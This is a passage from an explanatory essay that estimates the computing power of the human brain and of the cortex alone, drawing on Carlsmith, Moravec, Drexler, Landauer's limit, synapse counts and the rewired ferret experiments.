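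Much of the gap between these figures and Moravec's arises because the tasks differ. He estimated what it takes to find edges and movement, while the networks predict the timing of spikes, including details that the rest of the brain may ignore. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and a comparison with ordinary computer vision suggests that they use more computation than they need. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, identifies the main object, and uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second. The salamander network uses twice as much to process black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels. A classifier must do at least some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, and much that the retina does not.

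The networks could still underestimate the retina's computation, because they were trained on a narrow range of images and do not adapt to changes in light. Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence for figures above 10¹⁷. But like the deep network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron, they might use much more arithmetic than a better-designed program would need.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

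Artificial neural networks trained to classify images develop features that resemble those in the visual cortex, such as detectors for lines at particular angles. They also help to predict how cortical neurons respond. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used one to explain 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance in the spikes of neurons in monkey V1, the first cortical area to process vision. Other researchers have used such a network to design images that made neurons in V4, a later visual area, fire faster than natural images did.

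Carlsmith therefore asked what the brain would need if EfficientNet-B2 did the work of some fraction of it. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the classifier includes the right label among its first five guesses about 95 per cent of the time, which is close to a human score. People can recognise about ten images per second, so a fair comparison runs the classifier at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Let p be the share of the brain's capacity that people use for a comparable task, and let m be the factor by which the classifier would have to grow to match them fully. Then

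FLOP/s for the brain = 10¹⁰ × m / p.

| Estimate | Capacity used for the task | Share of the whole brain, p | Growth needed, m | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The shares of the whole brain are based on rough neuron counts, in which the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The cortex has a larger share of the brain's volume and energy use than of its neurons, so using either of those measures instead would raise p and lower the estimates.

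Both p and m are largely guesses. Carlsmith says he chose the growth factor of 1,000 more or less arbitrarily. When he wrote, image classifiers failed on slightly altered pictures that would not fool a person, and some lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on photographs taken in unfamiliar conditions. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including particular objects such as their own mug. The choice of task matters too, since EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as much computation per image as the classifier.

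More fundamentally, the share p may have no definite value. Carlsmith compares asking how much of the visual cortex a classifier replaces to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Visual areas do more than process vision. In mice, for example, activity in V1 also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze.

In the V1 recordings studied by Cadena and colleagues, what the monkey saw explained about 28 per cent of the variance in roughly half of the neurons, and the network explained about half of that. As a rough estimate, the network therefore explains 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07, or about 7 per cent, of the variance across V1. The high estimate assumes only 1 per cent, which seems cautious. But a network can explain variance in neurons' activity without performing the same computation, and Konrad Kording warned that a simple observation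 about a computer can explain half the variance in the activity of its transistors.

This method gives estimates well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if one assumes that a human-level classifier would need about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B2 and would still do only about 1 per cent of V1's work. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his range is not much too low, and the comparison can't support much more than that.

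### Speech and translation

Drexler (2019) applied the same reasoning to language in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He compared the fraction of a petaFLOP/s machine (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) that a program needs to do a task at human speed with the fraction of the brain that people use for an equivalent task. He argued that if the program needs the smaller fraction, the machine has more capacity than the brain.

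Take speech recognition. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could match or beat human accuracy at transcribing English and Mandarin, and it used about 10⁹ FLOP/s for one stream of speech, or a millionth of the machine. Drexler supposed that recognising speech takes more than a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then correspond to less than

10⁹ / 0.001 = 10¹² FLOP/s.

For translation, Drexler used Google's system, which needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assumed that the equivalent human work takes 1 per cent of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil had earlier reached 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a program that locates sounds, which used 10¹¹ calculations per second for work he assigned to 0.1 per cent of the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes Drexler's conclusion that petaFLOP/s systems exceed the brain's basic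 functional capacity.

His estimates leave a wide margin. Even if translation used only 0.01 per cent of the brain, the result would be 10¹⁵, which is within the machine's capacity. It is less clear that the tasks are equivalent, because a person listening to speech also grasps what the speaker wants and remembers it, which transcription does not test.

The method also has a selection effect, because it can use only tasks that machines already do well, and those may be the tasks that take a machine the least computation. Arithmetic is an extreme case. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one operation. Judging the brain by this task would put its total capacity at a few FLOP/s, which is far too low. The brain did not evolve to do long multiplication. It was under much more pressure to see and hear well, so vision and hearing are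 fairer tests. Reading and translating text are too recent for evolution to have optimised the brain much for them.

### What the brain's energy could pay for

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for some kinds of computation. Suppose a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what was there. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy, which measures how many states are possible, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

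energy per erased bit = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Most physicists accept the principle, and experiments since 2012 appear to have confirmed it.

The brain runs at about 310 kelvin. The temperature of the air outside does not matter, because the brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull. Erasing one bit therefore costs at least

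1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses between 10 and 20 watts, or joules per second. At 20 watts, it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

This is generous, because cells use perhaps 40 per cent of the brain's energy for upkeep, such as making proteins, and some of the rest to carry signals from place to place.

Anders Sandberg (2016) published a limit of 1.6 × 10²², more than twice as high. As Carlsmith notes, the difference comes from Sandberg's value for the energy needed for one erasure, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693) gives this value, so it is probably a mistake. The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

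### From erased bits to arithmetic

Converting a limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires further assumptions. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. If the brain performed only these operations, it could perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ per second. Circuits that multiply numbers also erase intermediate results. In an efficient digital design, multiplying two n-bit numbers erases about 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second.

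But the brain does not have to work like a digital multiplier, and in principle a computation does not have to erase anything. If a circuit keeps one of the two numbers it has added, it can recover the other from the sum, so no information is lost. Theorists have shown how to convert any program into reversible steps like this with a fairly modest increase in time and memory. A brain that used such steps could do so much computing with the energy it has that a conventional computer might need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match it.

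The energy limit therefore supports an upper bound on the arithmetic only if a useful operation in the brain uses up at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and if one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation achieves.

There is good evidence for the claim about energy. Splitting one molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (the Landauer minimum). On Lennie's figure of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, a spike in the cortex uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ kT, much of it to carry what may be a single bit. Signals in the brain also depend on chemicals that diffuse, and reversing diffusion takes energy. Engineers expect that computers that waste almost no energy would need extraordinarily precise hardware, which warm, noisy cells seem unlikely to provide. Even the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts, uses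 roughly a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP.

Biological processes can be more energy-efficient than this. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found that cells assemble proteins using only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought the brain might contain nearly reversible processes that contribute to its computation. Paul Christiano pointed out that if evolution had found useful reversible operations early on, brains might have relied on them from the start.

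The claim that one FLOP is enough for each operation is harder to test. When several channels in a membrane settle into a new balance, the event may use little energy, but a program may need many steps to calculate the outcome. Simulations of the brain's chemistry can therefore require 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more without breaking any physical law. The bound applies to the brain's useful computation, and anyone who believes that this computation lies in such chemistry has a reason to reject the bound.

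Christiano's preferred argument is that the brain can split at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. He was very confident that it would need to split at least ten to achieve as much as one FLOP does, in which case matching the brain would take at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The estimate from the deep network that imitates a neuron is higher, at 10²¹ FLOP/s, so if Christiano is right, that network does far more arithmetic than the neuron's useful work requires.

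Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that the brain's tasks need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He relies mainly on evidence that brain tissue is far from the limits of efficiency, and only indirectly on Landauer's principle. This upper limit of 7 × 10²¹ is too loose to help choose between more plausible estimates. If about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, it allows 70 million bit erasures per arrival.

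### Traffic between neurons

Computers and brains both use much of their time and energy to move information around. Using Lennie's figures, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates that the brain uses at least 10 per cent of its energy for communication. It suggests comparing brains and computers by how much communication they can handle, on the grounds that communication is easier to measure than computation.

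The unit is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by lines, which mathematicians call edges. To measure a supercomputer's TEPS, testers have it search a huge random graph by following edges outwards from a starting point, and they count how many edges it follows each second. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, so that every spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal. It uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and its result implies firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

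1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10¹³ TEPS

3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The fastest machine on the test in November 2014, Sequoia, reached about 2.4 × 10¹³, just inside this range. The largest graph in the test had about 20 times as many points as the brain has neurons, but each point had only about 32 edges, while a neuron has thousands of connections. AI Impacts expected this difference from the brain to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of edges. A spike may also carry more information than one step of a search, since its timing can matter, but one of the group's researchers thought this would change the result by less than a factor of two.

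To convert traffic into arithmetic, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they typically managed 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 530 FLOP per traversal. If the brain had the same balance of computation and communication, it would perform between

1.8 × 10¹³ × 530 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

and

6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 530 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The traffic measure, which AI Impacts presents as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, is less independent than that, because the usual method also begins by multiplying synapses by firing rate. The two differ only in the last step, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike and the traffic calculation uses 530, a number that comes from the design of supercomputers and has nothing to do with synapses.

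The upper end of 3 × 10¹⁷ is probably too high for this purpose. Engineers created the graph test because computers had become so fast at arithmetic that they could not move data quickly enough to keep up. A ratio of computation to communication taken from such machines therefore includes a lot of arithmetic capacity that they could not use on problems like the graph test. The ratio also changes with hardware, and Christiano noted that older processors had less computation for each unit of communication. The upper end therefore gives little reason to think that Carlsmith's range is too low.

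Christiano instead compared the brain with a single V100. He estimated that each spike carries about 10 bits, and that the brain sends 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances and 10¹¹ over short ones. The V100 can send 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second to other chips and move 10¹² to and from its own memory. Since the chip has at least ten times the brain's communication capacity, one might guess that its computing power, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, also equals or exceeds the brain's.

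The guess depends on which feature one compares. If each synapse stores about a byte, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses store as much data as 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the brain uses only a fifteenth as much power as one chip, which would suggest about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked the communication figures in detail and put little weight on them. Evolution and chip designers work with such different materials that there is no strong reason to expect brains and chips to have the same balance between memory, communication and arithmetic.

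### Why ten bits per second is not a limit

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and similar tasks, and concluded that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. Even experts at typing or video games never seem to exceed 10 to 50 bits per second, according to ZME Science. With so little output, the brain might seem to need very little computation.

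But bits of output measure how many possible actions a person chooses among, not how much computation it takes to choose well. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits by making one of them, whether they chose it at random or after an hour of analysis. The factoring problem in the argument about single neurons likewise has a short answer that can take an enormous calculation to find.

The brain also has to reduce a much larger flow of information to that low rate. By Sarpeshkar's figures, the retina takes in 36 billion bits per second and passes on 20 million. Only about 10 bits per second remain when a person acts on what they see, so the brain keeps about one in two million of the bits the retina sends. Someone dodging a flying rock needs only one bit, left or right, but has to work out the rock's path from the light reaching their eyes to get it.

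### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the estimates based on spikes, synapses and neuron models, and uses the other methods as checks on them. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and if the probability that the lower one is enough is just over one half, the requirement could well lie between them.

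He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than those to expect a higher one. Groups of neurons often behave in a coordinated way, so their activity has far fewer independent dimensions than there are neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If much of that duplication exists to average out noise, a computer could leave it out because its elements are far more reliable.

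An estimate based on counting neurons and synapses may also overstate the brain's useful computation, just as simulating a chip transistor by transistor takes more arithmetic than the chip itself performs. The V100, for example, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which can switch about 10⁹ times per second. Counting one FLOP each time a transistor switches gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip delivers. But an estimate could also be too low if it counts the wrong parts and misses something essential.

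The methods support one another to some extent. Moravec's retina estimate, the middle estimate from the visual cortex and Drexler's comparisons all fall at or below 10¹⁶, and none of them depends on a theory of what happens inside a synapse. But they are not fully independent, because they all assume that the computing power a program uses for part of a job is a fair guide to what the whole job needs. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates are probably all too low, since the parts that programs cannot yet do are likely to need more computing power.

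Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted took higher figures seriously. Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a model that simply sums its inputs. Applying that range to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the middle of the simplest estimate, would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Kording stressed that neurons are very non-linear and that learning probably involves many factors spread across each cell. Stephen Larson thought the most conservative estimate should be the default because so much is still unknown.

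## How much of the brain's computation belongs to the cortex

The estimate of C, the computing power needed to reproduce the cortex's contribution, depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. The cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons but probably more than nine-tenths of its synapses. An estimate based on neurons is therefore about 80 per cent lower than the whole-brain estimate, while one based on synapses is only slightly lower.

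### Neurons in each region

The standard counts come from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, who studied the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The older approach was to count cells in thin slices and multiply up, which works badly for a whole brain because some parts pack their cells far more densely than others. Azevedo and his colleagues got round this by turning the brain into a uniform liquid:

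1. They separated the cortex and the white matter under it from the cerebellum and from the remaining parts. They left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had not cut it at a consistent level.
2. They ground up each part in a detergent that dissolves cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Each nucleus stands for one cell.
3. They shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, stained them with a dye that sticks to DNA, and counted those in a small known volume. Scaling up to the full volume gave the number of cells.
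4. They added an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of glia, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample to find what fraction were neurons.

One brain took four to six weeks. The averages were as follows.

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Other cells | Share of brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and its white matter | 16.3 billion | 19% | 60.8 billion | 82% |
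| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 80% | 16.0 billion | 10% |
| Rest of brain | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 7.7 billion | 8% |

The antibody misses some kinds of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and the cells of the inferior olive, a brainstem structure. The missing cells hardly affect the cerebellum's total, but the figure for the rest of the brain is certainly too low. The hippocampus is not listed as part of the "rest", so its neurons presumably count as cortical.

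Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, accepts the method for the sake of argument but objects to drawing a figure for all humans from four brains. The four totals ranged from about 79 to 95 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is

86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion,

or 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84, and its average was 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, but within that group the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Christopher von Bartheld replied in 2025 that brains naturally vary and that rough averages are still worth having, according to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the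 Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026).

Counts of the cortex alone vary even more. Pittella lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each of them some people had at least twice as many as others. For a computing estimate this hardly matters. The Izhikevich model needs 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so running it for the cortex would take

13 × 1,000 × 16.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

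compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for all 86 billion neurons. The lowest and highest cortical counts would change the result only to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and 2.7 × 10¹⁴.

### Synapses in the neocortex

The best synapse counts cover only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (2003), Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues describe how they counted synapses. They cut small blocks of tissue at random from four regions of the neocortex and sliced them into sections 50 to 90 nanometres thick. Under an electron microscope, they compared neighbouring sections and counted only the synapses that appeared in one but not the other, so that they didn't count a synapse spanning several sections more than once. They divided the count by the volume examined to get the density, then multiplied the density by the volume of each region to get the total.

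*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimates that the neocortex of five young men had an average of 1.64 × 10¹⁴ synapses, with a standard deviation between brains of 17 per cent. To measure how much synapses decay after death, the researchers also kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days before preserving them. Synapse density fell by 3.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A later review from the same line of work, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), rounds the total to 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

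Other figures differ by a factor of two or so in each direction. Lennie's density and volume imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, while AI Impacts quotes a list that includes a count of only 6 × 10¹³. With 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and Carlsmith's ranges for firing rate and FLOP per arriving spike, the neocortex needs between

1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

and

1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

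Carlsmith's range for the computation done by synapses in the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The lowest figure for the neocortex is therefore higher than the lowest figure for the whole brain, which can't be right because the neocortex is part of the brain. This happens because Carlsmith's lowest count of synapses in the whole brain, 10¹⁴, is smaller than the number researchers have measured in the neocortex alone.

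His highest count has the opposite problem, because it assumes that every neuron in the brain has 10,000 synapses, and most have far fewer.

### Why the cerebellum has so few synapses

Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about five inputs each. The cerebellum also has about 15 million Purkinje cells, each with 10,000 to 100,000 inputs. Taking the higher figure for the Purkinje cells, the two types together have

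69 × 10⁹ × 5 + 15 × 10⁶ × 100,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹² synapses,

or just over 1 per cent of the number in the neocortex. If the 0.7 billion neurons counted outside the cortex and cerebellum have about 7,000 synapses each, the average that BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives for the neocortex, they add another 5 × 10¹². On these figures the neocortex has about 96 per cent of the brain's synapses. The cerebellar numbers are rough and the rest-of-brain neuron count is too low, but even if the synapses outside the neocortex were three times as numerous, its share would still be 88 per cent.

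Higher firing rates in the cerebellum could narrow the gap. If neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, synapses in the cerebellum would have to receive about 13 per second for the two regions to receive the same total number of spikes. Some cerebellar cells fire that often, but the average across the whole cerebellum would have to be that high.

The neuron-based estimate gives the cortex a small share because it assumes the same model for every cell, which is a poor assumption when one cell has five inputs and another has thousands. If a program used the Izhikevich model everywhere except in the cerebellum, and a simple threshold unit taking 100 FLOP/s there, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would need only 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the cortex's share of the total would rise from 19 to 93 per cent. Purkinje cells need a more detailed model, but there are so few of them that using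 the Hodgkin-Huxley model for each, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, would add only about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

### Energy and mass

The cortex's energy use points to a share between these extremes. Lennie's figures for the weight of the cortex and its glucose use per minute, at about 2.8 million joules per mole of glucose, imply that it uses

0.40 × 10⁻⁶ × 475 × 2.8 × 10⁶ / 60 ≈ 9 watts.

The cortex uses just under 9 watts, which is 44 per cent of the power of a brain that runs on 20 watts, or 74 per cent if the brain runs on 12 watts, the figure used by Sarpeshkar (1998). Energy use is only a rough guide to computation, but it suggests that the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons each do much less computation than the cortex's 16 billion.

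Methods like Moravec's scale up from the retina by volume, so they would give the cortex a share of the brain's computation roughly proportional to its mass. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass including white matter, or 42 per cent counting only grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Its share of Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second would therefore be roughly 4 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹³.

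### Estimates made for the cortex directly

Some well-known figures for the brain are really figures for the cortex. Sarpeshkar wrote that the human brain performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, and referred readers to his doctoral thesis, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997), for the calculation. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, give it as

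2 × 2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.5 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵,

where 2.4 × 10¹⁴ is the number of synapses "in each cortex" and 7.5 is the average number of spikes per second in the cortex. They do not explain the doubling. If it stands for two hemispheres, the total of 4.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses is about three times the measured number. Sarpeshkar later used 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, so it may stand for something else.

Either way, Sarpeshkar's figure already excludes the cerebellum, so taking 19 per cent of it to get the cortex's share wrongly removes the cerebellum a second time. The same mistake is easy to make with any estimate that uses a synapse count from the cortex.

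Martins and colleagues made their own estimate region by region. They wanted to know how much data a swarm of microscopic robots would have to record in order to monitor every synapse in a living brain. They sorted neurons into three electrical types, looked up the mix of types in each region, and multiplied the average firing rate by the number of synapses. In the cortex, 54 per cent of neurons were regular-spiking, 43 per cent bursting and 3 per cent fast-spiking. Their result for the cortex matches average rates of about 7.5, 30 and 50 spikes per second for the three types:

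0.54 × 7.5 + 0.43 × 30 + 0.03 × 50 ≈ 18.5 spikes per second

18.5 × 1.64 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁵ arrivals per second.

The whole brain came to 4.3 × 10¹⁵, so the cortex had 70 per cent.

The totals are much too high to be averages over time. The three rates are those such neurons might reach with suitable stimulation. The rate of 18.5 spikes per second is more than 100 times the rate Lennie calculated the cortex can sustain. The cortex's share is more believable, because lowering every rate by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

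But some of the inputs for the other regions are unreliable too. The amygdala, basal ganglia and thalamus all have about 6,900 synapses per neuron in the estimate, which suggests that Martins and colleagues applied one standard ratio to all of them. They also put 1.58 billion neurons in the basal forebrain, more than twice as many as Azevedo and his colleagues counted in everything outside the cortex and cerebellum. Martins and colleagues name the number of synapses in the cerebellum as their largest likely source of error.

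Ray Kurzweil arrived at a lower figure in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. He proposed that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, groups of roughly 100 neurons that each learn to detect one pattern, such as a stroke in a letter or a whole word. He estimated that imitating one cycle of a recogniser takes 3,000 calculations and that the brain runs 100 cycles per second:

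3 × 10⁸ × 3,000 × 100 = 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second,

which he rounded to 10¹⁴. This is 200 times lower than his 1999 estimate for the whole brain, but the cerebellum has little to do with the reduction. The 1999 figure counted spikes arriving at synapses, at 200 per second each, whereas the 2012 one counts the work of a program that does the same job as a group of neurons.

The 2012 figure also assumes about 30 billion neurons in the neocortex. With 16 billion, there would be only 160 million recognisers, and the total would fall to about 5 × 10¹³. A bigger problem is that the recognisers come from Kurzweil's own theory of how the neocortex works, so the estimate depends on that theory being right. Still, the result fits the synapse count fairly well. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a recogniser of 100 neurons with 10,000 synapses each would receive 100,000 to 1 million spikes per second.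 Kurzweil allows it 300,000 calculations per second, or roughly one per spike.

### How much the restriction saves

The table compares the cortex with the whole brain on each basis. The whole-brain synapse figures use the sum of regional estimates, about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, instead of Carlsmith's range. The energy row divides his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s according to energy use.

| Basis | Cortex | Whole brain | Cortex's share |
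|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich model for every neuron | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 19% |
| Izhikevich model, with threshold units in the cerebellum | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 93% |
| Deep network for every neuron | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 19% |
| Energy use | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 44% to 74% |
| Spike arrivals, from Martins and colleagues | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ per second | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ per second | 70% |
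| Synapses, at 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival | 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹³ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 96% |

The 19 per cent rows are the least convincing, because they count a granule cell as needing as much computation as a pyramidal cell. A share of half or more is more likely, which would make C at least 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if the whole brain needs 10¹⁵.

Even a share of 19 per cent would reduce the requirement only about fivefold, less than one order of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain covers four orders, and AI Impacts found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Replacing the Izhikevich model with the Hodgkin-Huxley model multiplies the computation needed for each neuron by about 100, a factor about 20 times as large as the largest possible reduction.

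## Arguments that general intelligence is the work of the cortex

The cortex's share of the brain's computing power would be enough for general AI only if general intelligence needs little or nothing from the rest of the brain. People who think this condition holds argue from the uniform structure of the neocortex, from a division of the brain into parts that learn and parts that set goals, or from comparisons between species. These arguments don't all concern the same parts of the brain, so they don't all support the same estimate of the computing power required.

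### The argument from uniformity

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex uses a single general-purpose method to process data, as *How uniform is the neocortex?* explains. He had found in the 1950s that stacked neurons in the area for touch respond to the same kind of touch. He came to see these stacks, called columns, as the repeating unit of the cortex. On this view, a visual area differs from an auditory one mainly because it receives different signals.

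Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to neuroscience, brought the idea to a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004). In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he added that each column learns its own models of objects, and that the columns use something like a vote to agree on what is present. Ray Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* also describes pattern recognisers that all work the same way, with simpler ones passing their results to others that detect larger patterns.

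The argument runs as follows:

1. The neocortex has much the same structure everywhere.
2. One area can take on another's work if it receives the other's inputs.
3. The best explanation is that every area runs the same learning method.
4. This method, given suitable inputs and experience, produces general intelligence.
5. General intelligence therefore needs only the computation that the neocortex performs.

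The evidence for a uniform structure is mixed. A 1980 study reported the same number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortex in several areas and species, except in the primary visual cortex (V1) of primates. *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) confirmed the counts with modern methods. But the number varies greatly across a wider range of animals. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports about 10,800 neurons per square millimetre in an African elephant, and cites 80,000 for humans and 123,000 for squirrel monkeys.

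These differences only slightly weaken the argument, because two areas could use the same method with different numbers of neurons. Hawkins does not claim that the areas are identical. In *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, a discussion on the forum of his company, Numenta, he wrote that Mountcastle knew there were variations and that the question is how much the areas have in common. He pointed out that V1 has extra layers in primates, while other mammals see without them.

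### The rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence that one area of the cortex can take on another's work comes from ferrets whose eyes send signals to the auditory cortex. Surgeons operate on the animals at birth, before fibres from the thalamus have grown into the cortex. They damage the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that normally receives signals from the eyes, and cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to the auditory thalamus, according to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*. Fibres from the retina then grow into the auditory thalamus, which still sends its output to the primary auditory cortex, so the surgery changes the input to this area but not the route from the thalamus.

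Primary auditory cortex (A1) normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that A1 in rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the retina instead.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed rewired ferrets striped patterns at different angles. Neurons in the ferrets' A1 preferred particular angles as strongly as V1 neurons do in normal ferrets, and neurons with the same preference clustered together. The layout was less orderly, however. Rewired A1 had only 1.1 "pinwheel centres" (points around which all the preferred angles are arranged) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1. The long-range connections within rewired A1 were partway between those of normal A1 and V1.

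A separate experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as sight or sound. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and left the other intact. They trained the ferrets to go left when the intact side received a light and right when they heard a sound, then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went left, as they had been trained to do for light. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, they stopped responding to the light in this way when the researchers destroyed the rewired A1.

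The same article argues that the result does not show that A1 gained a new ability, because any sensory area can detect a signal. This is a fair criticism of the left-or-right test. But telling wide stripes from narrow ones takes more than detecting a light, and the ferrets could also do this with the rewired pathway, though less finely than with normal vision.

A1 and V1 are primary sensory areas that receive signals from the thalamus, so the experiments don't show whether either could learn to plan or control movement. The poorer map in A1 also suggests that an area's inborn structure limits what it can become. Sharma and colleagues claim only that input shapes the circuits "within limits".

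### Inborn differences between areas

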